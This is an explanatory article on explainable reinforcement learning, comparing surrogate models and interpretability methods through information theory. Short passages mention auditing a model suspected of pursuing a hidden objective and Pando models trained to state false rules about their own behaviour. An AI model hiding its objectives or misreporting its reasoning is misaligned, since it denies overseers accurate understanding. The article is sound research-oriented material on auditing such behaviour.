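# Does an explanation of a neural policy tell us more than a surrogate model fitted to the same behaviour?

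## What are a policy, a surrogate and an explanation?

A neural policy is a neural network that chooses actions, such as moves in a video game or movements of a robot arm. A language model is also a neural policy if each token it produces (a word or a piece of a word) counts as an action. Engineers often train such networks by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions in an environment and receives rewards, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make better-rewarded behaviour more likely. The trained network consists of numerical weights that no one wrote by hand or can read like a program.

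Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to make these agents understandable. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) covers more than 250 papers from the field. Many of the methods it covers, like many newer methods for language models, rely on a second model that stands in for the policy or describes it. It is harder than it looks to establish whether the second model reveals anything about the policy, because a network can learn the game, or learn to copy the policy's behaviour, without showing how the policy works.

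### A policy on a small grid

A policy is a function whose input is a state, the description of the situation that the agent receives. Its output is either a single action (a deterministic policy) or a probability for each available action (a stochastic policy).

Grid-worlds are the usual teaching example. *Gridworld*, a web simulation of an example in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, has a 5 × 5 board and four actions, north, south, east and west, that each move the agent one cell. Our example uses the same board, with a robot that must reach a charger. The state consists of the robot's cell and the charger's cell, so there are 25 × 25 = 625 states, and in 600 of them the robot is not yet at the charger.

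The last layer of the robot's network produces one score per action. These scores are the logits. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a(s)}}{\sum_b e^{z_b(s)}}$$

Here $z_a(s)$ is the logit of action $a$ in state $s$, and the sum runs over all four actions. If the logits for north, east, south and west are 2, 1, 0 and 0, the probabilities are roughly 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 1000 to every logit, an example from McGill University's (2022) lecture slides on decision processes, leaves them unchanged. An investigator who sees the probabilities therefore knows the logits up to one shared constant. Seeing only that the robot went north reveals much less, since logits of 2, 1, 0, 0 and of 9, 1, 0, 0 can both produce that move.

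An episode is one run, from a starting state until the robot reaches the charger or its time is up. The sequence of states and actions along the way is a trajectory, and Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, writes its probability as

$$p(\tau \mid \pi) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The term $p_0$ is the probability of each starting state, and $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The policy supplies only the last factor. Over many episodes, some states occur often and others never. These frequencies make up the state distribution, which depends on both the environment and the policy's choices.

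That dependence can leave most states unobserved. Suppose the robot always starts in the bottom-left corner and the charger always stands in the top-right one. Suppose also that the policy always takes its highest-scoring action, which is north until the robot reaches the top row and then east. The robot crosses nine cells and makes a decision in eight of them. An investigator who records ten thousand episodes will still see only eight of the 600 states in which the policy has a decision to make.

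The same vocabulary fits a language model, where the state is the text so far. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for interpretability tools, uses an especially simple case, a policy with two actions. Its models read ten named fields, which might describe a car, and answer yes or no to a question such as whether to buy it.

### Data, access and copies

Behaviour data are an investigator's recorded pairs of states and actions. An investigator with black-box access can also submit states of their own choosing, but sees only the policy's outputs. It matters a good deal whether those outputs include probabilities or just the chosen action. White-box access adds the network's weights and its activations, which are the numbers its units produce while processing a particular input.

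The term "black box" can be confusing because it has two senses. Bekkemoen applies it both to systems whose mechanisms people cannot understand and to those whose mechanisms they cannot access. An investigator who has all of a network's weights has white-box access, even if they cannot understand how the network works.

An explanation could tell us more than a surrogate if it used information that we can get from a policy's internal states but not from its behaviour. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) calls information about a language model privileged when we can get it by inspecting the model's internal states but not through black-box access such as prompting. The next section defines this mathematically for a given set of inputs and outputs.

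A surrogate is a second model fitted to reproduce the policy's outputs without using its internals. Engineers have long built surrogates as faster approximations of slow computer simulations. In work on explanation, the surrogate usually has to be readable too. Saulières defines it as an interpretable substitute for an opaque policy, and the ICO's *Annexe 3*, guidance from the UK's data regulator, describes an understandable proxy, often a decision tree or a list of rules. But a second neural network as opaque as the first can also be an excellent surrogate, and it is a useful comparison because it can copy the policy well without being readable.

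Behaviour cloning trains a surrogate on the actions the policy chose. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) points out that this amounts to ordinary classification, with the state as the input and the policy's action as the correct label. Policy distillation trains the surrogate on the policy's full scores or probabilities instead. A local surrogate, such as one fitted by LIME, is a simple model that imitates the policy only near one state.

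Fidelity measures how well the copying went. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) treats the black box as an oracle and scores the imitator against the oracle's answers. For a deterministic policy $\pi$, a surrogate $g$ and a stated distribution $D$ over states, that is

$$F_D(g) = \Pr_{s \sim D}\,[\,g(s) = \pi(s)\,]$$

High fidelity on one set of states doesn't guarantee high fidelity on another. The surrogate rule "north until the top row, then east" has a fidelity of 100% on the robot's recorded states. If we move the charger to the bottom-right corner, the rule still sends the robot north. We can't tell from the records whether the policy would also send it north or would turn east at once.

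Fidelity is also different from doing the task well. A surrogate that goes east first and then north also brings the robot to the charger in eight moves and earns the same reward, but it agrees with the policy in only four of the eight recorded states.

Simulatability measures how well a reader, rather than a copy of the policy, can predict the policy's outputs on new inputs with the help of an explanation. The reader can be a person or a model. Zhong and colleagues measure something very close to this, which they call behaviour recovery. A language model receives ten of the policy's inputs with their answers, plus the output of one interpretability tool in some conditions, and must predict the policy's answers on inputs it has not seen. The condition without a tool is essential because a reader who already understands the task may predict well without an explanation.

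### What goes into an explanation

The surveys classify explanations in several ways, such as by their form or by whether they cover one decision or the whole policy. The useful classification for judging whether an explanation adds information is by what the explainer uses. An explainer is the method that produces the explanation, and it can use the policy's outputs, gradients or activations.

Many methods use only the policy's outputs. The most common are decision trees that imitate the policy through a series of simple tests on the state, and Saulières counts 17 works that extract one. Graphs come next. In *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method*, Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021) build a policy graph by running the agent many times, translating each state into a few simple predicates (for the robot, "charger is to the north") and counting how often each action follows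 each description. They then use the graph to answer questions such as what the agent will do in a given state, or when it takes a given action.

An explanation can be built from a policy's outputs without a surrogate. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) queries the policy itself. Starting from one state, it changes one factor at a time by the smallest possible step and searches outwards until it has mapped the connected region in which the action stays the same, along with the smallest changes that alter the action. For the robot, the explanation might be that it goes north wherever the charger stands in the top two rows, and that moving the charger down by one row makes it go east. Every entry in the map is an actual output of the policy, so the map matches the policy exactly within the region searched. However, the map depends on how the investigator divided the state into factors,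 and it can include states that no episode would reach.

A gradient measures how much an output, such as the logit for north, would change if one input changed very slightly. Calculating it requires white-box access, because it means working backwards through the network's weights. Displaying the gradients over an image gives a saliency map, which highlights the regions to which the decision is most sensitive. Milani and colleagues also list saliency maps made by perturbation, where the researcher blurs part of the image and watches the policy's output, and maps made from attention, the weights by which some networks combine parts of their input. Blurring needs only black-box access, while attention weights come from inside the network, so maps that look alike can require different access.

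Most of the recent work on language models uses activations as its data. A probe is a small model trained to predict some property from them, such as the robot's distance from the charger. Circuit methods trace which internal components pass signals to which others to produce an output. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) uses the inner computations of game-playing agents, either explicit plans or neuron activations, to predict the agents' later actions.

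An explanation can also be a verbal description. Li and colleagues examine methods that insert activations from a target model into the running computation of a second language model, the verbalizer, and then ask the verbalizer a question, such as which country a person in the text comes from. Patchscopes can do this without further training when both models are the same, whereas Latent Interpretation Tuning always trains the verbalizer first.

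These groups overlap. One tool in *Pando* uses an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder to break activations down into features, and then uses gradients to pick out the relevant ones. The explanation that a language model gives of itself is easy to misclassify. When a model writes "yes, because the price is low", the sentence is output that anyone with black-box access can obtain, although it reads like a report of the model's internal workings. Zhong and colleagues train some of their models to name the rule they actually follow and others to name a false one.

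### Why a good score is ambiguous

Suppose we train a network, the explainer, to read the policy's activations at each step and write a sentence such as "heading north because the charger is in the top row". Readers who get these sentences predict the robot's next move correctly nine times in ten. This accuracy doesn't by itself show that the explainer has found the reason for the robot's moves.

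It may have, but the activations probably also carry a description of the board, and anyone who sees the board and knows that robots look for chargers could have written the same sentence without knowing anything about this network. Alternatively, the explainer may have seen thousands of recorded moves during its own training, learned to predict them as a behaviour-cloning surrogate would, and learned to phrase each prediction as a reason. The score is nine in ten in all three cases, but only in the first does it reflect something the policy's internals supplied.

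Li and colleagues point out that a verbalizer's description may convey information held in the target model, information already in the target's input text, or information the verbalizer already had. Zhong and colleagues describe a related error, which they call the elicitation confounder. If an investigator could have recovered the behaviour just by questioning the model, a gain that seems to come from inspecting its internals may only reflect better questioning. In both cases, the score needs to be compared with that of a method that had the same data and the same opportunity to learn but no access to the internals.

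### Is a good copy enough?

People come to this subject with one of two opposed intuitions, and both are reasonable.

One view is that a good copy is all we need. A policy is a function, so a surrogate that agreed with it in every state would be the same policy, whatever network computed it. A policy also affects the world only through its actions. Someone who wants to know whether the robot will drive down the stairs needs a correct prediction, and a short decision tree with high fidelity provides one in a form that a person can check line by line. Anyone can also test claims about a copy. Climent and colleagues remark that it is hard to establish whether an explanation reflects the trained agent, so they turn the policy graph into an agent, let it act, and compare its behaviour with the trained agent's.

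The other intuition is that a copy can differ from the original. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the classic example. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history and does not use race. Because race correlates with both in the data, a surrogate could match the model's predictions fairly well with a rule about race, and a judge who read that rule as the model's reasoning would be badly misled. Rudin thinks something like this happened in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model involving race to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool, and accused COMPAS itself of depending on race. Milani and colleagues add that a surrogate learns only from the states in its examples and may fail in new ones. An auditor who suspects that a well-behaved model pursues a hidden objective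 cares most about those new states.

How much the two sides disagree depends on the policy. The robot has only 600 states, so an investigator can query every one and learn exactly how it behaves. The only remaining question is which computation produces that behaviour, and for many purposes the answer hardly matters. A language model has too many possible inputs to list, so the surrogate's output on unrecorded inputs is a guess at what the model would do, and knowing the mechanism might improve that guess.

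Rudin's argument also applies to tools that examine a policy's internals. A probe or a verbalizer is a second model too, and like a surrogate, it can rely on different features from the policy. Rudin recommends doing without the second model and, where the stakes are high, building policies that people can read.

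## What does it mean for an explanation to add information?

Suppose a policy moves a game character left or right. In every recorded state, a key and a door are on the same side of the character, and the policy goes to that side. Two rules fit the records equally well, "follow the key" and "follow the door", and the investigator has no reason to think either one more likely. Then a state comes up with the key on the left and the door on the right. The investigator can't predict the policy's move from the records, but could predict it with certainty from a correct explanation, such as "it follows the key".

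If the records had contained even one state with the key and the door on opposite sides, the same sentence would have added nothing. So a definition of added information must count only what the explanation contributes beyond the data the investigator already has.

### Measuring the gain

Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy. An outcome with probability $p$ has a surprise of $-\log p$, and entropy is the average surprise over the possible outcomes. The unit is the bit for base-2 logarithms and the nat for natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero.

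The gain from an explanation is the entropy that it removes:

$$I(Y;Z\mid B,X)=H(Y\mid B,X)-H(Y\mid B,X,Z)$$

$X$ is a new input, $Y$ is the policy's output on it, $B$ is the behaviour data and $Z$ is the explanation. The vertical bar means "given". $H(Y \mid X, B)$ is the entropy of the output for someone who has the behaviour data and can see the new input, and $H(Y \mid X, B, Z)$ is the entropy that remains once they also have the explanation. The first minus the second is the conditional mutual information $I(Y; Z \mid X, B)$. If the explanation comes from the policy's internals and this difference is positive, the internals have supplied privileged information about the policy's outputs, relative to $B$.

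A deterministic policy has only one possible output in each state, but the investigator is still uncertain about which policy produced the records. The calculation therefore needs a set of possible policies and a probability for each. *Pando* has such a set, because Zhong and colleagues drew each model's rule at random from a family of small decision trees. For a single deployed network, the investigator has to choose the set, and the number of bits depends on that choice.

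What the measure conditions on matters just as much. Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, proposed an earlier measure of this kind, the information between an explanation and a prediction given the user's background, which they represent by a summary of the input. In their example, a model predicts a pixel's brightness from nearby pixels, and the user's summary is the average brightness of those neighbours. The explanation is a selection of the neighbours, so it can add information for a user who knows only the average, but would add nothing for a user who already knew the brightness of every pixel.

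An explainer could also score well trivially, by running the policy on the new state and writing "it goes left because the key is there". That sentence contains the answer, so it would score a full bit under the formula, but the investigator could have got the same bit by querying the policy once more. For the score to measure anything else, the explainer must work without the policy's output on the new input. Zhong and colleagues meet this condition by running each interpretability tool only on the ten inputs whose answers the reader already has.

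### From information to accuracy

Most experiments report accuracy instead of bits. Zhong and colleagues prove a bound that connects the two. Let $\mathrm{Acc}^*(B)$ be the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach with the behaviour data and the new input, and $\mathrm{Acc}^*(B,Z)$ the highest accuracy with the explanation as well. For a policy that answers yes or no, with information in nats,

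$$0\le \mathrm{Acc}^*(B,Z)-\mathrm{Acc}^*(B)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,I(Y;Z\mid B,X)}$$

Their version also gives both predictors whatever verbal explanation the investigator can get by asking the model, which here counts as part of $B$.

The left-hand inequality holds because a predictor can always ignore the explanation. For the right-hand one, let $p$ be the probability of "yes". The best predictor picks the likelier answer, so it is right with probability $\tfrac12+|p-\tfrac12|$. An explanation that moves $p$ to $p'$ can therefore raise its chance of being right by at most $|p'-p|$. Pinsker's inequality limits $|p'-p|$ to the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new distribution is from the old one. The average of that divergence over all cases is the conditional mutual information. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the square roots is at most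 the square root of the average, which gives the right-hand inequality.

The argument also works for policies with more than two actions. The probability of the most likely action can't rise by more than the largest change in the probability of any set of actions, and Pinsker's inequality limits that change in the same way.

In the key-and-door state, the records leave one bit of uncertainty and a correct explanation removes all of it. The best possible accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. One bit is 0.693 nats, so the bound would have allowed a rise of 59 percentage points, slightly more than is possible. The gain over a whole set of test states depends on how many of them separate the two rules:

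| Share of new states with key and door apart | Information per state | Best accuracy without the explanation | Best accuracy with it | Largest rise the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 50% | 100% | 59 points |
| 10% | 0.1 bits | 95% | 100% | 19 points |
| 1% | 0.01 bits | 99.5% | 100% | 6 points |
| 0% | 0 bits | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The explanation is equally correct in every row. If the test states closely resemble the recorded ones, its advantage is half a percentage point or less, which a small experiment would probably miss.

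An explanation can also add information without improving accuracy. Suppose the data make "yes" 80% likely, and an explanation moves that figure to 90% in half of all cases and to 70% in the rest. The best prediction is still "yes" in every case, and it is right 80% of the time with or without the explanation, but the explanation has added about 0.05 bits of information. An experiment can detect this gain if it collects predicted probabilities, but not if it scores only the predicted action.

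By this measure, a false explanation can add as much information as a true one. An explainer that names the right rule nine times in ten supplies about 0.53 bits in the key-and-door state. One that names the wrong rule nine times in ten supplies the same amount to a reader who knows its record, because that reader can believe the opposite. In *Pando*, for example, the false explanations name only fields that play no part in the true rule, so an ideal reader who knew this could rule those fields out. The language model that Zhong and colleagues used as a reader lacked this information, and it did no better with the false explanations than without them.

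### Why a surrogate adds nothing

A surrogate trained on the behaviour data is the result of a training procedure applied to $B$ and some random numbers, which set the network's initial weights and the order of the examples. Call the surrogate $S$, the procedure $t$ and the random numbers $R$, so that $S=t(B,R)$. If $R$ has no connection with the policy, then

$$I(Y;S\mid B,X)=0$$

A surrogate fitted to a policy's recorded behaviour adds no evidence about the policy beyond those records, because anyone who has the data can draw their own random numbers and train a surrogate themselves. Receiving a finished one only saves them work. Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, prove more generally that processing the data, with or without randomness, cannot lower an ideal predictor's error under any loss function. This applies whether the surrogate is a readable decision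 tree or a large network, even if its fidelity on the recorded states is 100%.

Both possible policies would have produced identical records, so the surrogate's behaviour can't depend on which policy is the real one. If the surrogate goes left in the key-and-door state with probability $q$, it agrees with the key-following policy with probability $q$ and with the door-following one with probability $1-q$. Its expected accuracy there is therefore $\tfrac12 q+\tfrac12(1-q)=\tfrac12$, whatever $q$ is.

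The 50% is an average over the two possible policies, so testing on only one of them can mislead. A surrogate might favour keys because they take up more of the screen. It would then score 100% against a key-following policy, despite containing no evidence that the policy follows keys, and 0% against a door-following one.

The zero result depends on the surrogate being built from the behaviour data alone, and in practice developers often add something else, such as outside knowledge. A surrogate that starts from a pretrained language model may already have learned that game characters usually want keys. If policies do tend to follow keys, this is real information about $Y$ that isn't in the records. *Pando* includes a program that uses the fact that each rule is a decision tree. It samples many trees, keeps those that fit the ten recorded answers and predicts by taking a vote among them.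 On models trained without explanations it reached 77.1% accuracy without looking inside the policy, against 75.0% for a language model with the same ten answers. We can restore the zero by conditioning on the outside knowledge as well as the data. An ideal predictor who also knew that the rules were trees would learn nothing from the vote.

Extra queries have a similar effect. LIME queries the policy at new points and fits its local surrogate to the outputs, which are new behaviour data. A single query with the key and the door on opposite sides would give the investigator the same bit as the correct explanation. Extra queries can also be unintentional. Someone who trains fifty surrogates and keeps the one that agrees best with the policy on held-out states has used the policy's outputs in those states, so those outputs belong in $B$ too.

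### When the investigator can query everything

At the opposite extreme, the investigator has the policy's output for every possible input, as is feasible for the robot on its small board. The investigator can then look up the output for any input, so $H(Y\mid B,X)=0$ and an explanation can't reduce uncertainty about outputs any further. If the policy is stochastic and the records include its probabilities in every state, individual moves remain uncertain only because of the random draw, which understanding the policy better won't help predict.

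Between the two extremes, an explanation can add at most what the investigator would gain from knowing the policy completely. Xu and Raginsky call this gain the minimum excess risk. It is the gap between the lowest expected loss achievable from the data and the lowest achievable by someone who knows the model exactly. For yes-or-no rules without noise, they show that it shrinks at least as fast as $d/n$, up to a constant, where $n$ is the number of recorded examples and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of possible rules is. So the more data the investigator has, the less an explanation can add. But they assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so the bound may not hold once someone moves the robot's charger.

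Explanations can be useful even when they can't improve predictions. One benefit is that they can reduce the number of queries needed to reconstruct a model. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) points out that the gradient of a linear model with respect to its input is the list of the model's weights, so one gradient reveals the whole model. If the model had 1,000 inputs, an investigator who saw only its numerical output would need about 1,000 queries, after which the gradient would add nothing. For networks with one hidden layer, the same paper finds that gradients reduce the number of queries by roughly a factor equal to the number of inputs. This matters to a company that charges for each query or wants to keep its model secret.

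An explanation may also carry information about causes inside the network. Let $C$ be an internal fact, such as whether the policy searches for a route or recalls a stored one. $I(C;Z\mid B)$ can be positive when $I(Y;Z\mid B,X)$ is zero, because networks that act alike on every input can compute their actions differently. That information could help predict the network's actions if someone retrained it or edited its weights, since the records don't cover the altered network.

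### Readers with limited ability

All of these results concern an ideal predictor who extracts everything the data contain, which people and language models don't do. The gap can be large. An intercepted message in code is useless to a reader who can't decode it, yet in Shannon's information theory it contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the decoded text, because unlimited computation could turn one into the other.

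Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the ideal predictor with a limited set of predictors, written $\mathcal V$. The set might contain all linear models, or all networks of a certain size. Entropy becomes the lowest average surprise that any member of the set can achieve. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the theory to count only what a reader gains beyond a baseline. With the behaviour data and the new input as the baseline, the usable information in an explanation is

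$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to Y\mid B,X)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,X)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,X,Z)$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, this quantity equals the ordinary conditional mutual information. With a smaller set, computation can create usable information. For example, decoding the message adds nothing for a reader with unlimited computing power, which Shannon's measure assumes, but it adds a great deal for readers with limited computing power.

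A surrogate can create usable information in the same way. Suppose the key-and-door records are ten thousand screenshots, too many for a reader to study. Someone fits a small decision tree to them and reports that the character always goes to the side with the key and the door. On ordinary new states, where the key and the door are together, the reader's accuracy might rise from 50% to 100%. The tree came entirely from the records, so its conditional mutual information is still zero. This doesn't violate the bound that Zhong and colleagues prove, because the bound limits the accuracy of the best possible predictor, which was already 100%.

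We therefore can't use the bound to infer from an experiment with people or language models how much information an explanation added. If an ideal predictor improved by five percentage points, the explanation must have supplied at least $2\times0.05^2=0.005$ nats, but a person or a language model may improve that much even if the explanation supplied nothing new and only made the existing data easier to use.

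Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reach a similar conclusion about decisions. They prove that an explanation computed from a model's input and its prediction can't help an ideal decision-maker who already has both. Such an explanation can therefore help people only if they don't make full use of the input and prediction. They also reanalyse an experiment in which people judged, with help from an AI model, whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting words chosen by LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting words at random raised it by 7, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 10. Random highlights contain no information about a review, so something else must account for that gain. The participants were judging reviews, not predicting the model's behaviour, but explanations could also raise accuracy in a prediction experiment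 without adding information.

A second test by Guo and colleagues is closer to an audit of a policy. A language model judged whether another model's training data had included toxic comments, using up to five features from a sparse autoencoder. The features' estimated value to an ideal reader stopped rising after the third, but the language model's accuracy rose from 2 points above the baseline with three features to 4 points with five. These gains are small, and the language model was a stand-in for a human auditor, but the extra improvement appears to have come from better use of information already in the first three features.

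Limited readers can also miss information that is there. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation may hold a lot of information about an outcome, but in such a tangled form that a given reader can use little of it. A policy's activations may be like this, so even if a tool that reads them brings no improvement, they may still contain the rule in a form that neither the tool nor the reader could decode.

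Repeating the test with stronger readers can help separate new information from easier reading. As $\mathcal V$ grows towards the set of all functions, the usable gain from a surrogate must fall to zero, because a strong enough reader would find the same patterns in the records. A gain from privileged information can survive however strong the reader becomes. No experiment can reach the limit, so the trend is only suggestive, but a gain that disappears when a better language model reads the same data probably came from easier reading. Such a gain may be enough for someone who just wants good predictions, but it doesn't support the claim that the policy's internals supplied new information.

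### Estimating usable information

Usable information is more practical than Shannon information, which is hard to estimate for images, text or activations. Xu and colleagues show that when the set of predictors isn't too complex, an estimate from samples approaches the true value at a known rate. To estimate usable information, the investigator trains one predictor with the explanation and one without it, then compares their average log loss on new cases.

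Both predictors need the behaviour data, because an explanation may be informative only in combination with it. Training one predictor on the explanation alone and another on the data alone, then subtracting their scores, can hide this contribution. Suppose the explanation of the key-and-door policy is "the door has no effect". A predictor given only this explanation is 50% accurate, since the policy might go towards the key or away from it. A predictor given only the data is also 50% accurate when the key and the door are apart. Together, the explanation and the data imply that the policy follows the key, and accuracy rises to 100%. Subtracting the separate scores gives a gain of zero, although the explanation adds one bit to the data.

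Hewitt and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in ELMo, a language model from 2018. They measured how much its two upper layers reveal about a word's part of speech beyond what the input layer reveals. Subtracting the input layer's score from each upper layer's score gave 0.20 bits for the first upper layer and 0.16 for the second. When the predictor using each upper layer was also given the input layer, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the apparent difference between the layers.

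In theory the average gain can't be negative, because the definition requires that a reader be able to ignore the extra input. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that the gain can still be negative in a single case, when the reader would have predicted better without that input. A newer measure, epiplexity, estimates how much structure a computationally limited observer can extract from data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) cautions that it doesn't indicate whether the structure is relevant to a particular task, so it can't replace a measure tied to the policy's outputs.

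The best-known application to written explanations is REV, a metric introduced by Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*. It tests whether a rationale does more than restate the answer. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", the empty restatement is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One language model learns to predict the answer from such restatements, and a second learns to predict it from the restatement and the rationale together. If $v$ is the restatement, $r$ the rationale and $y$ the answer, the score is

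$$\mathrm{REV}=\log g[r,v](y)-\log g'[v](y)$$

where $g$ and $g'$ are the probabilities that the two models give to the answer. If the rationale raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the score is about 0.68 bits. A score of zero means that the rationale added nothing to the restatement, and a negative score means that it pointed away from the answer. Chen and colleagues compared REV with two older metrics based on the gain in accuracy from adding a rationale to the question. On a set of common-sense questions, the older metrics gave high scores even to the empty restatements, because a sentence that contains the answer makes the answer easy to predict. REV gave them low scores.

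REV measures only usable information. The restatement about mushrooms already contains the answer, so an ideal reader would have no uncertainty left, and the conditional mutual information would be zero for every rationale. A score can be positive only because the trained model extracts the answer from the restatement imperfectly. The two models are also trained on correct answers and rationales written by people, not on the outputs of the model under study. A rationale can therefore score highly by giving a good reason for the answer, even if that reason played no part in how the model under study chose it.

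## What do behaviour cloning and policy distillation already show?

A surrogate fitted to a policy's records shows how much evidence those records contain, but adds none. If a network trained only on recorded moves predicts 90% of the policy's new moves, an explainer that also reaches 90% has shown no benefit from looking inside the policy. Behaviour cloning and policy distillation therefore set the score that an explanation has to beat. Most published work on these methods measures how much reward the copy earns when it acts in the policy's place, rather than its fidelity to the policy.

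### Copying the chosen actions

In behaviour cloning, the surrogate $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable weights $\theta$, gives every action a probability, and training lowers the cross-entropy loss over the $N$ recorded pairs:

$$L_{\mathrm{BC}}(\theta)=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)$$

This is the surrogate's average surprise at the policy's actions.

A low loss on the policy's own states doesn't guarantee that the surrogate can act alone. In the grid example, the robot's records cover eight states. If the cloned surrogate wrongly moves east at the start, it lands in a cell outside those records, and its next move is a guess. Suppose that a surrogate has a 1% chance of error at each step in states the records cover, and that after its first error it acts wrongly until the end. Over 100 steps, it has a 63% chance of making an error and makes about 37 wrong moves on average,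 compared with one if it recovered after each error. While errors are rare, the expected number of wrong moves in this worst case grows with the square of the episode's length. In many tasks the surrogate does better than this, because it can return to states the records cover.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in 2011 called DAgger (dataset aggregation). A surrogate trained on the policy's own episodes acts in the environment, and the policy supplies the action it would have taken in each state the surrogate reaches. DAgger adds these state-action pairs to the earlier data, retrains the surrogate on the full set, and repeats the cycle. After the robot's surrogate strays east, the training data for its next version includes the policy's action for the cell it strayed into.

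Querying the policy produces new behaviour data, so a DAgger surrogate may predict the policy better than a cloned one simply because it was fitted to more data, from more useful states. An investigator who can query the policy should therefore compare an explainer with a DAgger surrogate. An investigator who has only an archive of old episodes can't use DAgger. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) gives this drawback as a reason for developing a method that works from a fixed set of records.

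Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) made the largest recent comparison in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They copied trained networks from a public collection into linear functions, decision trees and small neural networks of various sizes, producing about 40,000 surrogates. On simple control tasks and on simulated robots, the cloned surrogates earned less reward than those trained with DAgger. They think the cause is probably the mismatch between the states the policy visits and those the surrogate visits. Because they scored the surrogates by reward, the gap reflects the reward lost when a surrogate strays from the states the policy visits, and doesn't show that cloning predicts the policy badly within those states.

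### Copying the scores

Policy distillation uses more of the policy's output. Rusu and colleagues introduced it in *Policy Distillation* (2015), where the surrogate learns to match a whole distribution over actions. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the policy's distribution to the surrogate's:

$$L_{\mathrm{PD}}(\theta)=\sum_s\sum_a p_\tau(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{p_\tau(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)},\qquad p_\tau(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{z_a(s)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{z_b(s)/\tau}}$$

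The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the target distribution concentrates on the best action. With the logits 2, 1, 0 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. Raising it to 2 flattens them to 0.43, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.16, and lowering it to 0.5 sharpens them to 0.85, 0.12, 0.02 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches zero, all the probability goes to the top action, and the loss becomes the behaviour cloning loss.

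Engineers who distil image classifiers usually raise the temperature, because a classifier tends to put nearly all its probability on one label. Rusu and colleagues lowered it, because their game-playing networks output Q-values, which tend to lie close together. A Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and follows its policy afterwards, and one move rarely changes the final score much. Values of 10.0, 9.9, 9.8 and 9.8 give almost equal probabilities at a temperature of 1, but at 0.1 they give the same 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08 as before.

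A chosen action is one of four labels and carries at most two bits. The four probabilities also show which alternatives the policy nearly took and how close they came, which can settle questions that the actions leave open. In the key-and-door game, the recorded actions couldn't show which object the policy follows. But suppose the policy's probability of going left rises as the key gets nearer and doesn't change with the distance to the door. An investigator with the recorded probabilities could then tell that the key matters without ever seeing the objects apart, so the explanation "it follows the key" would no longer tell them anything new.

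Dispoto and colleagues say that policy distillation was originally meant to improve efficiency, since it can put one or more policies into a single, usually shallower, network. That network may be no easier to understand than the original.

### Trees that a computer can check

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, wanted policies whose safety an engineer could prove, so they turned networks into decision trees. DAgger can train a tree, but they found that it produced trees much larger than necessary. It counts every disagreement with the policy equally, although some mistakes are harmless and others end the game. Their algorithm, VIPER, weights each state by how much the worst action there would cost:

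$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

$V(s)$ is the expected reward from state $s$ when the policy chooses the action. In an open room, the expected reward might be 10 for the robot's best move and 8 for its worst, which gives a weight of 2. At the top of a staircase, the figures might be 10 and −90, which gives a weight of 100.

VIPER collects data as DAgger does, so the latest tree acts and the policy supplies the correct action for each state the tree reaches. Before each round of training, VIPER resamples the data in proportion to the weights, so the staircase state would appear about fifty times as often as the room. A standard tree-building program then fits a new tree, and after the last round VIPER keeps the tree that performed best in validation. For policies that output probabilities but no Q-values, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability in place of the Q-value.

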